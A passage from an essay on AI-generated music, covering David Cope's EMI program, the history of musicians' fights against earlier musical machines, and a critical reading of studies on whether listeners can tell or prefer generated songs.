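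1. It looked for "signatures", short patterns that recur in a composer's works. To catch varied repeats, it compared the intervals between notes instead of the notes themselves. In one sonata, Mozart follows a bar with intervals of (0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1) half steps with a bar of (0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1). The bars share fewer than half their pitches, but no interval differs by more than one half step. With a tolerance of one half step, the program counted them as the same pattern.
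2. It labelled every fragment by its function, such as the chord it belonged to and its kind of accompaniment. Signatures usually came near the ends of phrases, and the program kept them there.
3. It used the order of functions in one real piece as a template, filled each slot with a fragment that had the right label, and transposed the fragments so that they joined smoothly.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter summarized the method as "chop up; reassemble". The resemblance theory explains why the results could still sound sad. A drooping phrase from Chopin still droops in its new position, and the labels keep the program from putting it somewhere absurd.

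### The Oregon concert

In 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach to an audience at the University of Oregon, in a test organised by Hofstadter. One piece was by Bach, one by the computer program EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music at the university. The listeners had to say which was which. They took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's, according to Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*. Larson said it was "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

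The concert is fairly weak evidence. The audience heard only one piece of each kind, and Garcia gives no vote counts. Cope also admitted to Garcia, in an interview for *Oral History of David Cope* (2018), that he held back the pieces that had failed. Hofstadter's lecture audiences did better. He reports in *Sounds Like Bach* that about two-thirds of the listeners usually picked out the real Bach. But even experts could be fooled. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's. Researchers have since run larger blind tests on generators that produce the performance as well as the notes.

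EMI supplied only the notes, and the performance made a large difference. Cope recorded the first EMI album on a computer-controlled piano to show exactly what the program had composed, and reviewers complained that it sounded stiff. In Radiolab's *Musical DNA* (2010), he played two versions of one chorale, the first performed by a machine and the second by a choir. He called the machine's tones "terrible" and the choir's version "incredibly human". This is consistent with the view that only the sound matters, since the sound had changed, but at Oregon a person was still shaping every phrase.

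### What upset Hofstadter

Two years before the concert, Hofstadter had found an EMI mazurka in one of Cope's books and played it on his piano. He had loved Chopin all his life and was sure that no one could fool him. To his surprise, the piece seemed slightly nostalgic and a bit Polish, and it "did not feel emotionally empty". Hofstadter wrote in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

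Hofstadter had always taken pieces of music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", but EMI had never lived. In his gloomier moods he concluded that Chopin, music or the human soul was shallower than he had thought.

None of these follows from EMI's mazurka. EMI had Chopin's own music to cut up, so the piece may show only how much feeling survives in a few bars of Chopin. Hofstadter took only a little comfort from EMI's dependence on earlier composers, because he feared that music might be made largely of "riffs". Stravinsky was less worried. The Independent quoted his remark that when a computer had quantified his musical characteristics, he would "try to do something different". Hofstadter did have to give up his belief, similar to Tolstoy's, that being moved by a piece proves there is a soul behind it.

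In *Facing the Music*, Cope (1999) wrote, "The soul I hear, if indeed I hear one, is my own." He thought most critics were looking for excuses not to listen, and gave the example of a local reviewer who in 1989 panned an EMI concert two weeks before it took place. Cope also thought it would be tragic to ignore the beauty of a sunset because no human made it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks beauty requires a human maker, but it doesn't answer Dutton, whose point was about achievement.

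Cope told Pacific Standard about a chemistry professor who heard a piece by "Emily Howell" at a concert in Santa Cruz. The programme notes didn't mention that Emily Howell was another of Cope's programs, and the professor called the performance one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later he heard a recording of the same concert at a lecture by Cope. He said he could tell immediately that a computer had composed the music, because it had no heart or soul. We have only Cope's memory of this, and the professor may have responded differently partly because he was hearing a recording rather than a live performance. If the story is accurate, he was wrong to think he could hear that the composer was a computer, but that doesn't mean he was wrong to care.

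Another of Cope's stories counts against his argument. An elderly woman who loved Bach heard an EMI piece and told Cope's friend that it was beautiful. The friend started to tell her where it came from, then decided not to. Cope told Radiolab that he hoped everyone would react as she did in a hundred years, and "really just deal with the music itself". But if only the sound mattered to her, the friend could have told her where the piece came from without changing her opinion of it.

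### Why Cope destroyed the databases

One afternoon Cope clicked a button, and EMI produced 5,000 chorales in the style of Bach while he went out for a sandwich. Around 2004 he deleted almost all of its databases, keeping the program, the scores and a little data for demonstrations. He told Garcia that he was sick of people asking whether EMI had finished Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony, and that performers were afraid to play the results anyway. Another reason, according to Pacific Standard, was that well-known musicians kept calling to ask about performing EMI's works but felt the pieces weren't "special" enough, since the program could always produce more.

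Those calls are hard to explain if only the sound matters, because a chorale sounds the same whether or not 4,999 others exist. A defender could reply that people get bored with too much music in one style, though these musicians can hardly have listened to thousands of EMI's pieces. They seem to have been reacting to how easily Cope could make another, which is close to Walton's complaint about an all-powerful God and the Grand Canyon.

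Cope's next program was Emily Howell, which he fed EMI's output in the hope of getting new styles instead of imitations. It generated musical phrases, and he answered yes or no until he had a score. He insisted that he had composed everything EMI produced, and compared the computer to a shovel, which deserves no credit for the hole. If only the sound matters, it's hard to see why he minded who got the credit. He died in May 2025, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Howell Cope*.

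### People who can't play, and people who are barely listening

Cope turned to a program because he was stuck, but many people who use Suno never had the training to get started. Generators let someone who can't sing or play hear a version of the song she has in mind, and users such as the songwriter Tuttle think this is reason enough to welcome the technology. Critics can reply that she is choosing music rather than playing it, and that a teenager who learns the guitar badly gains a skill and perhaps some friends. That is a fair point about the teenager, but it applies less to a man whose hands shake too much to hold down a string, or to someone who would otherwise have made no music.

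The access argument is strong, but it gives little support to the view that only the sound matters. Shulman valued the songs he made with his five-year-old because of who had made them. And the pleasure people take in making music gives strangers no reason to listen to the result.

The sound view is more convincing when people use music for a practical purpose. Someone trying to fall asleep needs music that is slow, quiet and free of surprises, and doesn't ask what the composer felt. Human musicians have deliberately made music like this. Brian Eno wanted his ambient music to be "as ignorable as it is interesting", and by the 1990s he was using a program called Koan to generate it. In 2017 Cope expected computers to affect the people who write music for films and documentaries, where hiring a composer costs much more than using a computer. He saw no threat otherwise, because he thought people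 would enjoy both human and computer music.

People who don't care who wrote their sleep music may still care a great deal who wrote the songs they love. Similarly, few hotel guests wonder who painted the picture over the bed, but many would be upset to learn that a painting they treasured at home was a fake. Reactions to EMI seem to have varied in a similar way. Hofstadter was surprised that hardly anyone at his lectures felt threatened by the program. The people Cope saw hurt had spent much of their lives in love with dead composers and felt that EMI had cheapened the relationship.

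But music can move from one category to the other. A couple might first hear a song as background in a café and later dance to it at their wedding. Whether Suno generated it might not matter to them until then.

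## What earlier musical machines did to musicians

The argument from history doesn't need a theory of what makes music valuable. It rests on a pattern, which is that people have complained about new musical machines for more than a century and music has survived them all. Houghton (2026), in *Do Fans Really Care If Musicians Use AI To Create A Song?*, reports a recent version from the podcast hosts Michael Brandvold and Blasko. They say that purists objected to the electric guitar, the synthesizer and the sampler, and that AI is the latest step in the same cycle. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

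1. Critics said that earlier musical machines were soulless and would ruin music or musicians.
2. Audiences took to the machines anyway.
3. Human musicians kept their standing.
4. AI music generators are like those machines in the ways that matter.
5. So human musicians will probably keep their standing this time too.

One exception wouldn't refute this kind of argument. But musicians' "standing" can mean either admiration or work, and a violinist can easily have one without the other.

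### Sousa, the player piano and two cents a copy

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, the composer and bandleader John Philip Sousa (1906) called phonographs and player pianos (which play from punched paper rolls) a substitute for "human skill, intelligence, and soul". He compared them to the English sparrow, which people had innocently brought to America and which then drove out native songbirds. Much of this resembles Nick Cave's letters, but Sousa's main prediction was about amateurs. He thought that children who could hear music without practising would stop practising, and that amateurs and their teachers would eventually disappear, leaving only machines and professionals.

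Sousa's evidence was thin. He believed that families were buying fewer cheap instruments, and he told Congress that he had spent two summers in a big yacht harbour without hearing anyone sing. Amateurs had already been losing prestige before many homes had a phonograph. In *Machines, Music, and the Quest for Fidelity*, the historian Emily Thompson (1995) quotes an 1894 magazine complaint that "amateur" had become almost an insult, as people got used to hearing skilled professionals. Sousa correctly predicted that most of the music people hear at home would come from a machine, but amateurs did not vanish as he expected.

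Professional musicians did well at first. Brooks (1997), reviewing James Kraft's history of American musicians and recorded sound, says that vaudeville and other live entertainment kept booming through the first two decades of the twentieth century and employed thousands of people. In 1920, the job market gave little reason to share Sousa's fears.

Another of Sousa's complaints, quoted less often, was that companies that made rolls and records paid the performers but owed the composer nothing. The historian Patrick Warfield's *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”* (2009) shows that the essay was part of a campaign to change this. At congressional hearings that June, S. T. Cameron of the American Graphophone Company argued that he had already paid Sousa by buying the sheet music. If he sold Sousa a cornet, he said, he couldn't demand a royalty every time someone played it.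 Cameron also accused Sousa of hypocrisy, since the Sousa Band made records. The band eventually made about 1,770, though Sousa conducted at only three sessions.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that a piano roll wasn't a copy of the music. Congress changed the law the next year. Once a composer had allowed one recording of a piece, anyone else could make another by paying two cents for each copy.

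By 1923 Sousa was praising Thomas Edison, the inventor of the phonograph, for doing more than anyone to promote good taste in music. According to Warfield, he no longer mentioned the amateurs. Warfield thinks Sousa's earlier concern for them may have been sincere, and points out that his living depended on amateurs, who bought his marches to play at home and then bought tickets to hear the band. Sousa was self-interested, but he was right that composers were working for nothing, and they got paid because some of them complained.

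### Edison's singers and their records

Between 1915 and 1925 Edison's company put on thousands of "tone tests", in which a singer stood beside a phonograph and sang along with her own record. Sometimes she stopped and the record continued alone. Near the end someone turned down the lights, and when they came up the singer had gone. One reporter in Pittsburgh was "pretty sure" he could tell in the dark when the soprano Marie Rappold was singing, until he saw that she had left the stage. The *New York Tribune* had headlined its report of her 1916 appearance at Carnegie Hall "Edison Snares Soul of Music".

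The Edison demonstrations were poor listening tests. The soprano Anna Case admitted in 1972 that she had given her voice "the same quality as the machine", according to McKee's *Is It Live or Is It Edison?* (2015). McKee adds that Edison picked singers who were good at imitating their records, and used discs made specially for the demonstrations. Some of the glowing newspaper reports can't be trusted either, because Thompson found the same sentences in papers from Pittsburgh and a small town in Washington State. More attentive listeners noticed the imitation, including a Boston reviewer who remarked in 1915 that the contralto Christine Miller adjusted the power of her voice to match the record.

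By comparing records with live singers, people came to think of a record as real music, which Thompson thinks matters more than whether the audiences were really fooled. That change supports the claim that audiences take to machines, but her evidence also suggests they stayed interested in the singers. At one test in Washington State, the audience called the singers back for several more songs without the phonograph. A Canadian dealer told the company in 1922 that his customers wanted to see artists whose records they could buy.

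Edison refused to pay extra for stars when he thought less famous singers performed better. His rival Victor signed Enrico Caruso and Nellie Melba, and outsold him. When radio cut into record sales in the 1920s, the companies with stars survived best, and Edison stopped making records in 1929. This is evidence that record buyers were attached to particular artists, but Edison's sales may also have suffered because his discs wouldn't play on Victor's machines.

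The *Tribune*'s reporter had joked in 1916 that nobody would need to pay "gigantic salaries to mere human beings" any more. The joke was badly wrong about a few singers, whom recording made more famous than ever. But Edison's audiences were accepting recordings of human singers, which is little evidence of how they would have reacted to a voice that no person had sung.

### What sound film did to cinema musicians

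Silent films needed live music, and in 1928 about 20,000 musicians worked in American cinemas. Within two years 9,885 of them had lost their jobs, according to government figures quoted in *The Birth of the Talkies*. In New York the number of cinema musicians fell from 3,200 to 1,500 between 1928 and 1931. Other counts from the time vary widely. *Labor Troubles*, a history of the period, reports that in August 1928 Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, put his union's losses at only about 350 jobs, and that another musicians' organisation claimed the next year that 35,000 musicians were unemployed.

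The Depression began at about the same time, so it isn't clear how many of these people would have kept their jobs if films had stayed silent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) tried to find out by studying Washington, D.C., where every cinema had already switched to sound and which it believed had suffered less from the slump than any other city of its size. The city's cinemas were segregated. Those for white audiences had employed 178 musicians, including eight relief players, and 108 of them lost their jobs. Those for Black audiences had employed 23, of whom 21 lost their jobs.

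The bureau then traced what had happened to 101 of the white musicians about a year after the cinemas let them go.

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music, mostly in restaurants and hotels | 11 |
| Part-time work in music, including teaching | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
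| Unknown | 8 |

Some musicians did fine. One had been studying law while he played, started work as a lawyer within a week, and was happier for it. But an organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher in his old cinema at $10, plus $15 for doing its advertising. Another organist, a widow with two children, went from $42.50 a week to $16 in a department store. Neither organist expected to go back to music.

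People who say technology creates new jobs can point to radio. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But the 81 musicians it used over four weeks in April 1931 earned about $63 each for the whole period, while a cinema job had paid $75 to $90 a week. The bureau couldn't tell how many of the 81 had been out of work, and some musicians held several jobs at once.

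Other people gained much more. Assistant projectionists in Washington, who had earned about $15 a week, became full operators earning at least $40. Hollywood wanted theme songs, and Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 for the music and lyrics of their first sound picture. Sound film may have done little harm to everyone's wages combined, but the projectionists' raises did not help the widow in the department store.

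### 1.8 million signatures against the robot

The musicians fought back, but neither strikes nor violence stopped cinema owners from disbanding their orchestras. In St. Louis, after a long dispute, one owner agreed to keep a few players on full pay for performing about ninety seconds at each show. In East St. Louis, someone bombed a cinema that musicians were picketing, and the police blamed union activists.

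The American Federation of Musicians also appealed to the public. It set aside as much as $500,000 for a campaign and placed an advertisement in about 600 newspapers. The advertisement showed a robot tearing at a harp while a dog howled (TIME, *Weber v. Robots*). In later versions the robot put instruments through a meat grinder or tried to soothe a baby. In one advertisement the union said that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied all the "music" for thousands of theatres, and in another that robots have no soul, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*.

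People seemed to agree. The union invited readers to join its Music Defense League by mailing in a coupon, and in March 1930 it announced that 1,785,229 had done so in sixty days. Even if the union's figure is right, the support made little difference, because the public kept going to the talkies. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) observes that Americans loved to support underdogs as long as it didn't affect them, and joining the league took only a stamp, while a boycott would have meant giving up the pictures.

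Weber predicted that the public would "tire of mechanical music" and want the real thing, but he was wrong. He also predicted that the only living thing around a cinema would soon be the person selling tickets, and he was right at least about the musicians losing their jobs. The union's New York branch told the *New York Times* that its campaign was a "fight for reemployment," not a fight against canned music (Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*).

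There is no sign that sound film made anyone think less of violinists, but goodwill towards musicians in general did almost nothing for those who played in cinemas. Most of the audience had come to see the film, and few of them can have known the second violinist's name.

### Petrillo stops the records

James Petrillo, who took over the union in 1940, thought Weber had been too accommodating. In 1942 he called his members out of the recording studios. According to Brooks, he said openly that he wanted to destroy the record industry because it was taking work from live musicians. President Roosevelt asked him to end the strike for the sake of wartime morale, but Petrillo refused.

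The strike lasted until 1944. It failed to destroy the industry, an attempt Brooks calls doomed, but the companies agreed to pay into substantial funds for musicians whom recording had put out of work. Petrillo won this because his members made the recordings that were replacing them, and the companies couldn't make new ones without them.

If earlier machines did less harm than musicians feared, one reason is that musicians complained and sometimes won. Sousa's campaign helped composers get their two-cent royalty, and Petrillo's strike won funds for displaced players. Optimistic accounts of this history leave out such fights and dismiss the complaints as something that faded once people got used to the machines.

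### From synthesizers to Auto-Tune

In May 1982 the Central London branch of Britain's Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesizers and drum machines, according to Duxson (2022) in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, though people often attribute the vote to the whole union. The singer Barry Manilow had toured with synthesizers in place of several orchestral players, which gave work to keyboard players but left string players without it (MusicRadar, *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*). The musicians complained that music was "being threatened as an artform" (Q107, *How Synthesizers Cost Jobs in the Early 80s*).

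The ban looks absurd now, and MusicRadar calls the affair "ridiculous". Synthesizers didn't destroy music as an art, and audiences came to admire people who played them well. The string players' complaint was more reasonable, because a few keyboard players could now do the work of an orchestra section. The chart success of synthesizer players like Gary Numan didn't help string players.

Drum machines raised the same worry about drummers. Figures for lost session work are much harder to find than those for cinema orchestras, so it's hard to say how much damage the machines did. Drummers as a group kept their reputation, and people came to admire programming beats as a skill in its own right, because a person still chose the patterns that drum machines of that period played, often one hit at a time.

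Sampling is a stranger case. In 1969 Gregory Coleman of the Winstons played a drum solo of about six seconds on a song called "Amen, Brother". Producers later copied it into thousands of hip-hop and jungle tracks, and it became one of the most famous pieces of drumming ever recorded. Sampling made Coleman's playing far more admired, which is roughly the opposite of what people usually worry machines will do, but he got no royalties. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using part of a Gilbert O'Sullivan song, in a judgment that began "Thou shalt not steal." Record companies then became much more careful about getting permission.

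Auto-Tune, software from 1997 that corrects a singer's pitch, fits the optimistic argument best. Cher's "Believe" made its robotic effect famous the following year, and in 2009 Jay-Z, tired of the effect, released "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)". Singers still have work, and Auto-Tune is still in use. But Auto-Tune needs a singer, so it is about the least useful comparison for a program that doesn't.

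### The complaints people remember

People went on admiring performers after each of these machines arrived, and recording made a few of them far more admired. Work for cinema musicians, however, collapsed within a few years and never came back. The claim that human musicians kept their standing is therefore true of admiration but not of employment in general.

Past fears about musical machines can seem more mistaken than they were because people tend to retell the funny ones. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* calls the robot advertisements "amusing", and Sousa's warning about shrinking chests is funny too. His complaint about unpaid composers isn't funny, so it rarely comes up, although he was right and Congress largely agreed with him. People also stop noticing a loss after it happens, which is why cinema audiences today don't wonder where the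 orchestra went.

Successful musicians also tend to leave fuller historical records. Sousa died rich and famous, and historians have plenty of his letters, speeches and press cuttings. We know about the organist who became an usher only because someone from the Bureau of Labor Statistics came to his door. The choice of sources can also distort our view of old warnings about machines. Someone who looked only for warnings that now sound silly would conclude that nearly all of them were.

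The argument still has some value. Predictions that audiences would reject a new machine, or lose interest in musicians because of it, have often been wrong, but predictions that a particular group of musicians would lose its work have been much more accurate.

### Are generators the same kind of machine?

Companies took musicians' work without asking long before AI, though critics of AI music often say that training models on artists' recordings without permission makes this time different. Roll makers used Sousa's marches without paying him, and Cameron claimed that buying one sheet of music was payment enough. An AI company could make a similar argument in court today. The history is encouraging on this point because Congress found a way to make the roll makers pay.

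The 1909 remedy would be hard to apply to generated music. A roll of "The Stars and Stripes Forever" contained Sousa's march, so anyone could count the copies and multiply by two cents. A generated song may draw a little on millions of recordings, and there is usually no way to tell whose. Petrillo's funds are a better precedent, because they paid musicians as a group without tracing each record to the player it had put out of work. Today's musicians have less to bargain with than his members had. They can withhold permission for training, and Universal and Sony are suing Suno, but a company that already has a trained model doesn't need them to record anything new.

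In 1906 a San Francisco newspaper told Sousa that talking machines would advertise his band and make people "anxious to hear the real thing", and it was probably right. Even if musicians were paid, a generated march in his style with no name on it would not advertise him or any other musician.

Another difference is that generators can produce new music without limit, which matters most to musicians who make recordings. Every new film needed a new recording session, so the public's appetite for novelty kept some musicians in work, whereas a generator can satisfy that appetite without a session. The difference matters less to a cinema pianist in Omaha. As a defender can point out, records were already unlimited for practical purposes, since 300 players in Hollywood could supply thousands of cinemas, and people have only so many hours in which to listen. But abundance might also make people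 value scarce human music more, much as performers lost interest in David Cope's program because it could always write another piece. That would help musicians whom people seek out by name, but do little for the rest.

The most serious difference between AI generators and earlier machines is that generators make the musical choices. A phonograph stored someone's performance, a player piano needed someone's composition, and a synthesizer needed someone to play or program it. Only users who do much more than type a prompt can fairly give the usual reply, which is that Suno needs a person too and that people once said producers with samplers weren't musicians.

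Listeners have accepted a machine's output as music before without accepting its operator as a musician. In 1916 the Aeolian company sold a phonograph with a kind of shutter, called the Graduola, for changing the volume. The company promised in advertisements that owners could use it to express their own musical instincts. Thompson reports that the idea never caught on, and that few people today think playing a record is like playing an instrument.

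If listeners treat prompting the same way, they may find nobody to admire in a fully AI-generated track. Almost all the evidence that esteem for musicians survives new machines comes from cases where a human performer, composer or programmer was still involved. Caruso's fans could go on loving him on record because he was the one singing. How listeners respond to a generated song depends a good deal on whether they can hear that it has no human performer.

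## Whether listeners can tell machine music from human music

The best-known figure on this question comes from an October 2025 survey in which the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which were fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025), the streaming service that had commissioned the survey, announced that 97 per cent of people "can't tell the difference" between AI-generated and human-made music. Ten months later, the headline of *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (Sayers, 2026) still stated that only 3 per cent of listeners can tell. The fact-checker Black Dot Research also called the claim accurate in *Did a survey find that 97 percent of people can’t tell* (2025), and concluded that listeners can no longer reliably tell the two kinds of music apart.

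The figure is genuine, but what it counts is how many people failed to get a perfect score on a three-question quiz.

### How 97 per cent of listeners failed

In the Ipsos test, two of the three tracks came from a music generator and one from a human band. According to Terrence O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* in The Verge, listeners passed only if they judged all three correctly, so someone who got two right counted as unable to tell the difference. This standard is strict, since a listener who judges each track correctly 80 per cent of the time has only a 51 per cent chance of getting all three right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

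A perfect score is also hard to get by luck. The odds depend on the answer choices, which Deezer's release doesn't list.

| How people guess on each track | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| "AI" or "human", equally often | 12.5% |
| "AI", "human" or "don't know", equally often | 3.7% |
| "AI" one time in five, otherwise "human" | 3.2% |
| What Ipsos observed | about 3% |

O'Brien says that people had to guess which of the tracks, "if any", were completely AI-generated, which suggests two possible answers per track. If so, about 1,125 of the 9,000 people would have got all three tracks right by tossing a coin, but Ipsos found that roughly 270 did. Something must have pushed people towards wrong answers, though it needn't have been the music. Two of the three tracks were AI-generated, so people who were guessing and reluctant to call a track AI would have done badly, and anyone who assumed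 that there was only one AI track was certain to fail.

If there was also a "don't know" button, 3 per cent is close to what random clicking would produce. In that case, people who said they weren't sure were counted with those who were fooled.

O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people with the same question. Only one person got all three right, but 13 of the 30 single judgments (43 per cent) were correct. This is much less dire than the headline, as he says, but random guessing would get about 15 right, so his listeners showed no sign of being able to tell either. Several of them told him that one song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that they suspected a trap and guessed it was real.

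The choice of tracks is another reason for caution. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). A sample of 9,000 people gives a very precise result for those three recordings, but it is much weaker evidence about music in general, because a different human track might have produced a very different result.

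Deezer has also published figures on whether people notice AI-generated music outside of tests. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent brought at least one such track with them. If the two groups were alike, at least 31 per cent of people would have a generated track in their playlists while believing they had none (74 + 57 − 100). They may not be alike, and one track among hundreds is easy to miss. The comparison also relies on Deezer's own detection software, which the company has an interest in promoting. Still, it suggests that people fail to notice a lot of generated music when they aren't listening for it.

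### Suno songs from Reddit, human songs from before Suno

*Echoes of Humanity*, a Brazilian study by Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), provides a much more informative test. The researchers collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, excluding joke songs, rather than generating music themselves. The human songs were by independent artists on Jamendo and came from a dataset that other researchers had gathered in 2019, four years before Suno's release. This rules out some of the "human" songs having been secretly generated.

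Listeners heard the songs in pairs, one from each source. The researchers made two kinds of pair:

- For random pairs, they drew one AI song and one human song from each of five genres and matched them by chance, so a human metal track might come up against AI pop.
- For similar pairs, they used software that turns a recording into a list of numbers, so that recordings that sound alike get similar lists. They kept ten closely matched pairs, each within a single genre.

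Each participant heard two random pairs and two similar pairs in shuffled order. A fifth pair, used to check attention, combined the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with an AI song that begins with a statement that it isn't human. Of the 653 people who logged on, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven and had never heard any of the other songs, which left 1,232 answers.

Every pair contained exactly one AI song, but listeners could also answer that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't say.

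| Answer | Share of answers | Marked as |
|---|---|---|
| One particular song is AI | 57% | Right if it was that song |
| Both are AI | 20% | Wrong |
| Neither is AI | 16% | Wrong |
| Can't say | 7% | Wrong |

Among the answers that picked one song, 60 per cent were right. The figure was 53 per cent for random pairs, which is statistically no better than chance, and 66 per cent for similar pairs, which is clearly better. These figures are the ones usually quoted, but they exclude the 43 per cent of answers that did not pick one song. Of all answers, only 34 per cent were right (0.57 × 0.60). If everyone who picked a song had guessed at random, 28.5 per cent would have been right, so listeners did between five and six percentage points better than guessing.

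That understates how well listeners did, because someone who answers "both" is right about the AI song and wrong about the human one. If each song is scored separately and people who couldn't say are left out, about 56 per cent of judgments were correct. The same answers can therefore support a headline that two-thirds of guesses were wrong or one that listeners beat chance. Deezer got its 97 per cent by using the strictest scoring available.

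Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity between the two songs in a pair helps listeners spot the AI one. This is plausible, since listeners can compare the singing more directly in two songs of the same style than in a pop song and a metal song. But the two sets contained different songs, with only five AI songs in the random set and ten in the similar set, and those ten may just have been easier to spot. When the researchers used a statistical model that allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the evidence for an effect of similarity became weak (p ≈ 0.10, so chance alone would produce an effect this large about one time in ten).

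The 53 per cent for random pairs comes from about 350 answers, too few to rule out a true rate of 57 per cent, so it doesn't prove that listeners can't tell the difference. An ability that small would hardly help anyone judge a single song in a café, but if it held across many songs, it would mean that some audible difference remained.

### Who notices, and what they notice

Some people were much better than others at telling machine music from human music. Those who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a right answer, compared with people who had played for less than a year. Other things being equal, that would raise a 50 per cent chance of being right to about 78 per cent. People who already knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't. The odds fell by around 3 per cent with each extra year of age, so a 57-year-old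 had roughly 40 per cent of the odds of a 27-year-old.

Five to ten years of formal musical education seemed to make people worse at telling machine music from human music. This is probably a statistical artifact, because people with a lot of formal education also tend to have practiced a lot, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed practice from the model.

Listeners who knew about AI music did better, which suggests that people can learn what to listen for, though perhaps keen listeners are more likely to have tried Suno. Most of these listeners were young Portuguese speakers, and many were recruited through social media posts by a university's music and computer science departments, so the general public may well do worse.

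Listeners also left 317 comments on their choices. Remarks about the voice, the sound and the technical quality accompanied right answers more often than wrong ones. One person "could hear the air in the microphone" on the p's and b's. Another noticed a noise at the end of each word, and a third thought the singer never breathed. When the researchers looked only at songs with lyrics, success on similar pairs rose from 66 to 75 per cent, which also suggests that the voice helped listeners. Longreads' *ai is coming for music too* (2025) quotes a newsroom quiz that fits this pattern. James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review tested his colleagues on twelve genres, and they averaged 46 per cent, with instrumental music among the hardest.

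The cues could mislead people, though. One listener thought a track sounded "too perfect" to be human, while another decided a song was AI-generated because the voice wasn't fluid enough. People gave the same kinds of reasons for calling a song human as for calling it AI-generated.

These findings bear on the complaint that generated music sounds soulless. A few listeners wrote about human feeling, but much of what listeners noticed was technical, such as missing breaths and strange consonants. A company can fix those faults, but adding breaths to a song doesn't put a person with something to say behind it. A case against AI music that rests on what people can hear therefore depends on Suno not improving.

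Suno has improved. Scientific American pointed out that a more advanced model was already available when the Brazilian results appeared, and the company has since replaced its whole range with v6. Listeners may be improving too, as more of them learn what generated songs sound like. A 2025 test cannot show whether Suno or its listeners are improving faster.

### When listeners prefer the machine

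Other researchers have asked people which music they prefer, and the results have changed a good deal in a few years. In a test reported in *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023), fifteen volunteers heard short pieces by composers and by an AI program. The volunteers told the two apart 91 per cent of the time and found the composer's piece more beautiful 87 per cent of the time. This was an easy test because the program's melodies were close to random, with rests in irregular places.

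In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) took descriptive tags from human tracks on Jamendo, such as a genre, an instrument and a mood, and gave them to twelve music generators. More than 2,500 people then heard pairs of ten-second clips and answered the question "What music clip do you prefer?" Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio all beat the human recordings, Suno v3.5 by a wide margin. *TuneJury* (2026), which reuses part of the same data, gives the two Suno versions scores of 67 to 69 per cent, again above the human tracks.

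Listeners preferred songs from three of the twelve AI generators to songs by human musicians, but they preferred the human songs to those from the other nine. Figueiredo and colleagues describe this as a general preference for AI songs, which is too broad. The finding still matters because the three included the generators that ordinary people were using.

How much the finding matters depends on how well listeners can judge music from ten seconds of it. The researchers used only instrumentals, so listeners had no vocals to judge by. They cut the ten seconds with the most energy from longer tracks, so listeners couldn't hear how a whole track developed. The participants were all between 18 and 34. The human music came from independent artists on a free music site, who may not have been able to afford polished recordings, and none of the clips came from a record that people already loved. Suno's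 tuning on users' preferences probably helped as well, since the researchers asked participants almost the same question.

So the result is good evidence that people who hear short clips of unfamiliar instrumental music will often choose the generated one. This is roughly how people hear music in a shop or in an advert they are half-watching, but it is very different from how a fan listens to an album.

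*Melody or Machine* (2025) reports a blind comparison that asked listeners a different question, "Which song sounds more realistic?" The researchers converted the answers into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Udio songs from the researchers' own collection scored 1,093, while Udio songs from an existing dataset scored 887, so the first group would be expected to win about 77 per cent of comparisons with the second. The choice of songs can evidently change a result considerably, even when they all come from Udio.

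Listeners in that comparison rated songs from some generators, including Udio, as more realistic than the human songs. That is odd if "realistic" means "made by real people", so listeners may have been rewarding polish. People have learned what a finished song sounds like from decades of edited and pitch-corrected records, and a human singer recording at home can fall short of that standard more easily than Udio does.

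Claims of success with classical music deserve more suspicion. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that 56.6 per cent of listeners found an AI piece in Beethoven's style more human-like than real Beethoven. Among twenty highly trained musicians, nine picked the Beethoven as the human piece, nine picked the machine's and two were unsure. The paper concludes that even experts can't distinguish the program's music from Beethoven's, but eighteen definite answers about two samples can't establish that. We'd expect an even split if the experts were guessing, but it could also easily happen if they were right 60 per cent of the time. Like the 1997 concert in Oregon, the study shows that a program can fool trained people with a well-chosen piece.

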